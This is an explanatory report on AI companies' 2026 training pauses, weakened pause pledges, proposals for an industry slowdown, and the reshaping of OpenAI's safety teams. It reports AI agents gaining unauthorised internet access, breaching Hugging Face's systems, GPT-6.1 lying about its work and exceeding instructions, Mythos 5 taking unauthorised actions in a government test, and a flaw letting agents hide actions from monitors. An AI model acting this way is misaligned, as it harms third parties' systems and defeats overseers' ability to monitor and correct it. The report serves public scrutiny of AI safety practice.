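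OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, about six days after the pause began, but only disclosed this on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It said it resumed because it had tightened security, cut the models off from the internet and had teams of AI agents look for ways out. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that OpenAI had left a few connections open for tasks such as logging and checking identities. The agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost all of these connections. OpenAI then fixed the flaws it had found and imposed stricter limits on the network.

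Those are substantial reasons to resume, and finding so many flaws suggests the search was serious. But outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the repairs were sufficient. In a separate pilot review earlier that year, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Reuters reported that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but that the two groups hadn't verified this.

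Outside testers had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio (2026), a group that studies biological risks, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that it had access from 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. It found that an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening when OpenAI's separate filters were switched off. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused all of them. SecureBio tested for biological misuse, so its report can't show whether GPT-6.2 still had the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. Comparing the two models' results on the same tests for deception and overstepping would show that.

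### Did the published rules stop anything?

| Decision | Stated reason | Length | Commercial position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays open-weight model, July 2025 | More safety tests | About 3 weeks | The model was free |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking ability | About 9 weeks until general sale of a similar model | Earlier Claude models were on sale |
| OpenAI slows Astra, August 2026 | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | At most 4 weeks until release | Trying to regain the initiative from rivals |
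| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | A model gained internet access | About 6 days | GPT-6 Astra had just launched |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and unauthorised actions | 2½ to 7 weeks until GPT-6.2 | GPT-6 models were on sale |

OpenAI's slowdown of Astra is the best evidence that release gates work. The company had a written rule, its tests gave a worrying result, and it acted before it was certain. It released Astra four weeks later, which is consistent with the gate working, since such a rule is meant to make a company add safeguards. But the release also shows that OpenAI could satisfy its own rule quickly, even though Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model.

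The cancellation of GPT-6.1 was harder to predict from the rules, because the model failed on its behaviour rather than on a capability threshold. After overruling testers' doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to let bad behaviour block a launch, and the cancellation looks more like the company keeping that promise. Beaumont reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns about GPT-6.1, and this time the company listened. A record of what the Safety Advisory Group recommended would show whether leaders accepted its advice or acted without it.

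### Would it have happened without the Hugging Face breach?

In February 2026, OpenAI read its framework narrowly and launched GPT-5.3-Codex without a safeguard that critics believed the framework required. In August it slowed Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had a dangerous ability. The breach happened between these two decisions. A source told Axios that the breach had begun a broader shift in how AI companies thought about developing models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

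This isn't conclusive, because Astra was also a more capable model, and OpenAI had interpreted uncertain results cautiously before. The company may also have learned something about its models from the breach, as well as being embarrassed by it. Researchers at the AI companies were reportedly finding that the problem was older and more widespread than they had thought. It is sensible for a company to change its mind on learning this, although it would have been better to learn it without damaging anyone else's systems.

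Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government test (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that such pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

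Political pressure could also have contributed to OpenAI's summer slowdown. TechSpot wondered whether a threat by Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced it, citing his post of 10 August, three days after the company said it would slow Astra. But OpenAI never said exactly when its two-week training pause began, so the dates can't show whether the threat had any influence.

The pressure was even stronger by the end of September, when it would have been awkward to announce a model that lied about its work and exceeded its instructions. OpenAI confirmed the end of GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) that the company apologised on the day of the meeting for its models' access to Australian agencies in June.

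The early cases are the main evidence that companies can hold back models without a public incident. No public accident forced OpenAI to postpone its open-weight model or Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, and OpenAI suspended its long-running model after its own staff noticed failures. The evidence suggests that companies mostly restricted access to finished models before the breach, and were also willing to interrupt training afterwards.

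### What the caution cost

Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even $15 million is less than six hours of OpenAI's revenue at its reported rate in early 2026. The company continued to work on products for customers during the August pause. OpenAI said its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't give a total cost. The investigation was probably a small part of that total.

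The monitoring may prove to be the largest expense because it continues after a pause ends. OpenAI will pay for extra computing power every time it trains or tests a model under the new rules. The cost will also grow with sales, because OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026, according to Nolan. They would otherwise have been improving products that customers pay for. If both companies keep spending this way after attention moves elsewhere, that will be better evidence of a change in priorities than another short pause.

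Cancelling GPT-6.1 was easier for OpenAI than it sounds, because customers still had reason to stay and few of them knew what the cancelled model could do. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. Nine days after the cancellation, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an update to the smaller models. It evidently sold a smaller model from the cancelled generation too, since Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares GPT-6.2 Sol's prices with those of GPT-6.1 Sol.

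The August slowdown was riskier for OpenAI than cancelling its next model. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative in the AI race, and OpenAI hoped to do so with Astra. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models the week Astra came out. Under the race model, a company in this position would cut safety work to catch up. OpenAI accepted some delay instead, though nobody knows whether it would have accepted three months. By the end of September it was selling a model that, by its own account, surpassed Anthropic's best, so it had less to lose by cancelling the next one.

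### Caution as publicity

Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and a reputation for caution could reassure investors, as well as large customers who were about to give AI agents access to their systems. Nolan thought they seemed to be competing to look more careful about safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left.

How they announced the pauses gives this reading some support. OpenAI publicised its September pause at once but waited 22 days to say that training had resumed, so the public could easily have believed that a six-day pause was still going on. One innocent explanation for the delay is that the agents' search had turned up a flaw in widely used software, and publishing the details before the software's maintainers had issued a fix could have helped attackers. But OpenAI could have announced the restart without describing the flaw.

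Anthropic's summer pause is harder to explain as publicity. On 14 August, Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it revealed that it had stopped some training for several weeks after the July incidents. The pause had therefore probably begun before the 14 August statement, when Anthropic was getting no public credit for it. Anthropic may have waited to announce the pause because it wanted to avoid alarming customers or to finish its investigation first.

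A safety pause can be sincere even if the company benefits commercially from the publicity. A delay would be better evidence of sincerity if the company made it without announcing it, and outsiders learned of it later from court records or an auditor. The evidence would be stronger still if the delay lasted months, followed a private test result and let a rival take customers. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra came closest to this. The company acted on its own tests while trying to catch up, but it announced the decision immediately, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and had the model on sale within a month.

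## Why have companies weakened their promises to pause, and could they slow down together?

AI companies say they weakened their pause pledges because of competition. They argue that if a careful company stops alone, it may only let a careless one take the lead. By late 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were proposing that companies slow down together, but none of their proposals yet combined a fixed limit, an independent inspector and a penalty for cheating.

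### How competitors got into the promises

A pause pledge is a company's promise to stop training or releasing a model if its safeguards fall short of what the model requires. Anthropic made the best-known one in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a similar promise to governments, saying they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. The companies set those thresholds themselves, but they made no exception for what their rivals might do.

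The companies' own policies did make such exceptions, and these grew broader.

| Date | Company | What it said about competitors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its use of the recommended safeguards might depend on whether other companies used similar ones |
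| February 2025 | Meta | It would stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It promised to delay only if it was clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals could show they were safe |

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing any model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards. When OpenAI added its exception, it set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders could easily check for an announcement, but they would have to trust OpenAI's judgement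 about overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this exception.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, went further. Anthropic separated the plans it expected to carry out whatever others did from a more ambitious set of safeguards for the whole industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It still promised to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defined as able to compress two years of AI progress into one:

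- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would delay until it could argue strongly that it had contained the catastrophic risks. The promise would lapse once it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
- **All its close competitors are careful.** If it had strong evidence that every company with such a model could make that argument, it would delay until its own precautions were at least as good.

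Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, where the race model predicts the most danger. In return, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, though it called the goals "not hard commitments".

Anthropic revised the policy twice in April and again in May. It had evidently not restored its unilateral pledge by September, when its chief executive still listed limits on the pace of AI among the steps that would require other companies to join in.

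### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's case for dropping the pledge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The danger to the public depends on what all the frontier developers do together.
2. If one company pauses, the others will probably carry on.
3. The developers with the weakest protections will then set the pace, and the company that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest.
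4. A lone pause could therefore make the world less safe, so no company should promise one regardless of what its rivals do.

Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

The first premise is most convincing for misuse. If three models on sale can already help a novice make a weapon, holding back a fourth won't achieve much. The premise is less convincing for models that act against their developers' wishes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and a pause at OpenAI before the test would have prevented the breach regardless of what Anthropic or Google did.

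The evidence from 2026 on the second premise is mixed. Soon after OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, Altman told staff that the company might slow its most advanced development more generally and that he hoped its rivals would follow, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. Within weeks, Anthropic's chief executive also publicly called for a slowdown. But OpenAI's rivals were still updating their leading models when Astra came out.

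Whether the third premise holds depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that pauses for six weeks will keep its researchers and most of its customers, but one that pauses for two years may not. The premise also assumes that the company is more careful than its rivals. Every company can believe this about itself, and none will pause if they all act on that belief.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't justify dropping the pledge completely. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for a fixed period, say three months, which would have given other companies a chance to respond without Anthropic losing its place at the frontier.

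### What is a conditional promise worth?

Promises to pause that lapse under competition fail when they are most needed, which is when rivals are close and a company would lose a lot by stopping. A company loses least by pausing when no competitor is close, and a responsible one might do so then without having promised anything.

Semafor quotes an Anthropic board member who preferred the new policy's flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In Homer's story, Odysseus knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. This would not have helped if he could untie himself once he heard the song.

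Critics also worry that each exception will justify the next. Suppose three companies' filters each stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a fourth company launches a similar model with a filter that stops only 60%. If the three only had to stay more protective than the fourth, each could drop to 61%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent a drop that large in one step. But if one company drops to 95% and judges the added risk to be small, the next can measure its own reduction from 95% instead of 99%.

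The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The dates in the table fit their complaint, since four companies added exceptions for competitors within 16 months. The safety frameworks had spread from company to company in much the same way. However, there is no public evidence that any company added its exception because another had.

Anthropic also loosened its policy for reasons that had little to do with rivals. In March 2025 it stopped promising to define the tests for its next safety level before developing models at the current one. That May it stopped requiring its standard for more dangerous models to cover theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic argued that people seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to trick a model than to steal it. The argument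 is reasonable, but making the change so close to a launch invites suspicion.

The damage to trust may matter more than any single rule. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. If that conclusion is right, companies will struggle to trust each other's promises to slow down together.

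In Anthropic's defence, it changed the promise openly and, by its own account, before the situation it feared had arisen, which is better than breaking it at the last minute. Both Anthropic and OpenAI later interrupted training in 2026 without any unconditional pledge to do so, but they decided for themselves when each pause began and ended. A clear pledge would have let outsiders judge whether those pauses came too late or ended too soon.

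### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face breach had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents, with similar faults, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

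He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. They couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand, and he believed that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

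Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. That step requires a company to give up some secrecy but not to slow down, so slowing down still depended on other companies, as it had in February.

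Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

### Is it legal for competitors to slow down together?

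The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. A promise to hold back better products looks, on its face, bad for customers. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his essay and wanted the US government to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions.

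On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok), alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs relied on public statements, without leaked emails or secret witnesses. They presented Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's response as an acceptance, and Lehane's remark as confirmation that the companies had been in contact. They didn't allege that the safety concerns were fake. They also used Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Using the request this way could discourage other companies from asking permission.

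The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, because competitors may lawfully make similar decisions independently. They may also struggle to show that development has slowed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported in November that outside evaluators had found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic might have moved even faster without the alleged agreement, but that is hard to prove.

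Companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

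This suspicion is only partly fair. A limit on the most capable models would restrict the leaders first, so it could help smaller companies catch up. But the leaders would save a lot of money if they could all stop racing to train bigger models and keep charging customers the same prices.

Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. For example, the Justice Department can tell companies in a "business review letter" whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that suppressed competition.

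Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case that could create legal problems for AI companies that agree to slow down. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe. They would probably face less legal risk if they adopted a shared testing standard, which each could meet as quickly as it was able to.

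### A limit on how well models predict text

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies could base common limits on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 10% each time, its perplexity is 10, and if it improves to 20%, its perplexity falls to 5. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called pretraining loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions, so a limit would be a minimum that companies promised not to go below until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

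On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI could exceed human abilities, and each show they had adequate safeguards before passing a limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

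They did say the first threshold should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI had already found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than the model before it, so a strict version of this rule could affect models already on sale.

Perplexity is useful because it is a single number and has continued to track progress while models have outgrown many other tests. But it measures a model as it is at the end of the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability after that. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3.

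Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a complete set of rules would have to make up for the drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. In Lorica's summary, such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Pachocki had himself listed advances outside pretraining among his proposal's weaknesses.

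Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a simple way to cheat such a limit. A company could build an excellent model that never used the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would seem incapable. Auditors would catch this trick easily, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed how it split text into pieces or trained its model to predict several words at once, since it might have honest reasons for either.

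Like Kaplan, they expect researchers to keep discovering better training methods during a slowdown. A company that left the agreement could jump ahead by applying a year's worth of unused discoveries at once, and an outsider could steal those discoveries. They still think the limit would be worthwhile, because even a temporary delay gives more time for safety work, and companies could improve the rules later. They would be much keener on a version that also restricted research into better training methods.

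### What would an agreement need?

A working agreement would need a measure of what companies are limiting, a way to check that they comply, a penalty for breaking the rules, and enough members that outsiders can't overtake them. The three proposals only partly meet these needs.

| Proposal | Measure | Verification | Penalty | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | No specific limit on pace | Outside evaluators inside each company | None beyond exposure | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators |
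| Altman and Brockman, November | Perplexity, with no first limit | Nobody named | None | No announced signatories |
| Kaplan, December | Loss is useful but insufficient | Published his company's figures | None | Anthropic offers to collaborate |

Anthropic has suggested other measures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These measures are closer than perplexity to what Amodei fears, but they are harder to compare between companies. Two companies could easily disagree about whether an engineer who approves an AI's plan has done 5% of the work or half of it.

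METR's evaluation, which found that Anthropic's development had doubled in speed, is an early test of verification. Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access and let them publish their main conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. That worry is legitimate, and every company in an agreement would have it. Competitors would have to accept an evaluator's word that a rival was complying, without seeing much of the evidence.

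Good verification could also bring Anthropic's conditional pledge into effect. In February, the company promised to match its rivals' precautions if it had strong evidence that all of them were careful, but it admitted that it would often lack the information to tell. Evaluators working inside every frontier company could supply that evidence.

The simplest penalty is for everyone else to resume work when one company cheats. This would deter cheating only if the others noticed before the cheat had built a large lead, and the stock of unused discoveries would make such a lead easier to gain. Companies could instead sign a contract with fines. But like a price-fixing cartel, the agreement would need something to measure, a way to detect cheats, a punishment and enough members, so the more effective it was, the more it would look like a cartel to a court. A government could impose the same limits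 and fines by law without this problem.

The members' lead over everyone else limits how long they can slow down. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped improving their models and the next-best developer was six months behind, they would have about six months before it caught up. They would have longer if they only slowed down, and less time if someone stole their methods. Amodei wanted to gain an extra year or two. Without a lead that long, the three companies would need to bring in Meta, SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers, some of which answer to governments that American waivers and contracts can't bind.

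## What has happened to safety teams' staff, budgets and place in the company?

Safety researchers can use the extra time from a slowdown only if their companies have given them enough staff and chips. OpenAI has closed three safety teams since 2024, and its remaining safety staff now report to a research executive. The strongest evidence that safety work has been crowded out is that OpenAI publicly promised one team a share of its computing power and apparently gave it far less. Outsiders know much less about the other companies.

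### A fifth of the computing power

In 2023 OpenAI gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced the division with three teams, according to a report by The Information summarised in *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed how dangerous the models were, and Superalignment looked for ways to control future AI smarter than people.

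OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* gave the team four years to solve the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The team planned to build an AI system that could do safety research about as well as a person, then use it to help control more powerful systems.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and the team's were always far below that. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused this team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the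 shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker put the team's share at 1–2% in April 2026, on the company's oldest hardware.

The words "to date" limited OpenAI's promise to 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then tripled every year, the promised chips would make up less than 7% of it after one year and about 2% after two. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. Under the last schedule, OpenAI still had time to keep its promise when it dissolved the team in May 2024. It doesn't appear to have published any figures showing that other safety researchers got the chips instead.

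The reason for the shortage is less clear. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence at the company. That suggests office politics played a part. Another source said the team had struggled to get chips from the start, which suggests that OpenAI never properly budgeted for its promise. None of the sources connected a refused request to a particular product. So there is good evidence that a safety team lost computing power, but weaker evidence that the power went to product work.

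### Five teams in three years

| OpenAI team | Its job | What happened | What happened to its people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more intelligent than people | Dissolved, May 2024 | Both leaders resigned; OpenAI reassigned about 25 others |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how to prepare for human-level AI | Disbanded, October 2024 | Its leader resigned; others moved to different teams |
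| Mission Alignment | Keeping AI "safe, trustworthy" and in line with human values | Disbanded, February 2026 | Its leader became "chief futurist"; others got new roles |
| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks | Divided by subject, July 2026 | Its head moved to a narrower job |
| Safety Systems | Safeguards and tests for current models | Moved under research, July 2026 | Its head resigned |

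The three teams that OpenAI closed mostly worked on problems beyond the next product. OpenAI folded Superalignment into its wider research (Goldman and Kahn (2024), *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). When AGI Readiness closed, some of its work went to OpenAI's new chief economist, but its leader, Miles Brundage, didn't specify where the rest of the staff were going (Fortune, 2024). The newsletter Platformer broke the news that Mission Alignment had ended, and OpenAI then confirmed it to TechCrunch (Ropek (2026), *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

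Altman and Brockman explained this shift in May 2024, saying they wanted to put more effort into testing models under development and less into theories about controlling future ones. This is a reasonable research strategy, since people can learn more from a model they can experiment on. But Superalignment's four years would have run until July 2027, and the problem OpenAI set up the team to solve is now much closer, with AI already doing a growing share of the leading companies' research.

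The Preparedness team lasted longer but kept losing its leader. OpenAI moved the first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*) that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group had taken over its governance. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as the new head in February 2026, and he held the job for about five months.

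OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded Preparedness in July 2026. It told The Next Web that separate research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

Jain had taken charge of safety systems only that month. Maxwell Zeff reported in WIRED that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving after a reorganisation that joined safety to research. Jain became interim head and reported to Mia Glaese, whose role expanded from research and alignment to all of research and safety. Glaese reported to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. By mid-August OpenAI was calling Jain its head of safety, without "interim".

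Other safety staff left at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist who had led Mission Alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and in 2025 chaired the Safety Advisory Group. It also lists Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*). In October the company fired three more safety and alignment employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Two of them had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

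Executives outside safety were also leaving OpenAI. Business Insider counted twelve executives who left in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. OpenAI was replacing many of its leaders while preparing to sell shares, and safety leaders may have been no more likely to leave than commercial ones. But replacing a leader doesn't require changing the department's reporting line, and in July OpenAI did both for safety systems.

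### What happened at the other companies

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff into the group building its generative AI products. In February 2024, Google DeepMind brought several teams together in a new organisation for AI safety and alignment. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, described OpenAI's handling of Superalignment as similar to recent changes at both companies. If he is right, OpenAI's reorganisations were less unusual than the publicity about them suggests.

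Anthropic has hired some of the people who left OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Sutskever, joined Anthropic in May 2024. The OpenAI co-founder John Schulman followed that August but left within six months. Moves like these reduce one company's safety staff without reducing the industry's. In 2026, Anthropic also moved product engineers to security and other staff to safety work. It has had departures too, including one of the safety researchers in Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026).

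Reports have put xAI's whole safety team at two or three people, so one resignation could remove a third or half of the company's dedicated safety staff. A team of that size cannot run a serious programme of biological, cyber and behavioural tests unless staff elsewhere in the company do most of the work.

### How many people work on safety?

The most widely quoted headcount comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg Opinion column published in March. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the count as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

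Olson called her figures "a rough estimate", and Mentat points out that they come without a definition of a safety role. Different definitions could change the result several-fold. Suppose Heron's developer employs 4,000 people, including 60 who study how to control AI, 80 who test models, 200 who deal with abusive users and 160 who protect its computers. Safety staff are 1.5% of the company if only the first group counts and 12.5% if all four do. Both figures would be accurate, but a critic would probably cite a lower one than the company's press office would.

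Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who disclosed the Indian test of GPT-4, gave a narrower count. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of future human-level AI, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. The other 14 or so had left the company, so this is better evidence of a loss than the closure of a team. Goldman named ten of those who left, so outsiders can check much of the count. But Kokotajlo himself had left in April, and he said some of those who stayed were doing similar work in other teams. His figures also exclude people who worked on the safety of current models, a group that may have grown.

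*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts publications instead of staff. It covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and an AI model judged from each title whether the work was about safety. This method applies one definition to all three companies, but companies have commercial reasons to keep their best training methods secret and to publicise their safety research, so safety's share of publications probably exceeds its share of the work.

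The trend would be more useful than any single count. Days after Olson's column, news reports said that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce during 2026. It would need almost 400 safety staff by the end of the year to keep the same proportion. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it has hired them. An annual figure with a fixed definition would show whether safety staffing was keeping pace, and separate totals for catastrophic risks, harm to users and security would reveal cuts in one area even if another grew.

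Team closures are even harder to interpret than headcounts. If OpenAI moves 25 people to other teams, they may carry on with the same research, so that only the old team's name is lost. But they may instead spend the next year making a product more reliable, which ends the original work without changing the company's safety headcount. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know what the staff worked on afterwards and how many chips they had. OpenAI rarely gives those details when it announces a reorganisation.

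### Separate teams or embedded ones?

Where safety staff sit in a company affects what they can find out and what they can stop. Suppose Heron's biology testers work alongside the people training the model. In February they notice that a new set of practice problems is making it better at planning dangerous experiments, and they persuade their colleagues to remove the problems. A separate team might first see Heron in April, when undoing the damage would take weeks of retraining.

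In May, however, the testers get their inconclusive results and want a month for the trial with novices. If they are embedded, they share their colleagues' 1 June deadline, and the manager who decides their promotions wants to meet it. A separate team with its own boss can insist on the trial more easily. But it may know less about what is happening inside the project, and the product staff may treat it as an obstacle.

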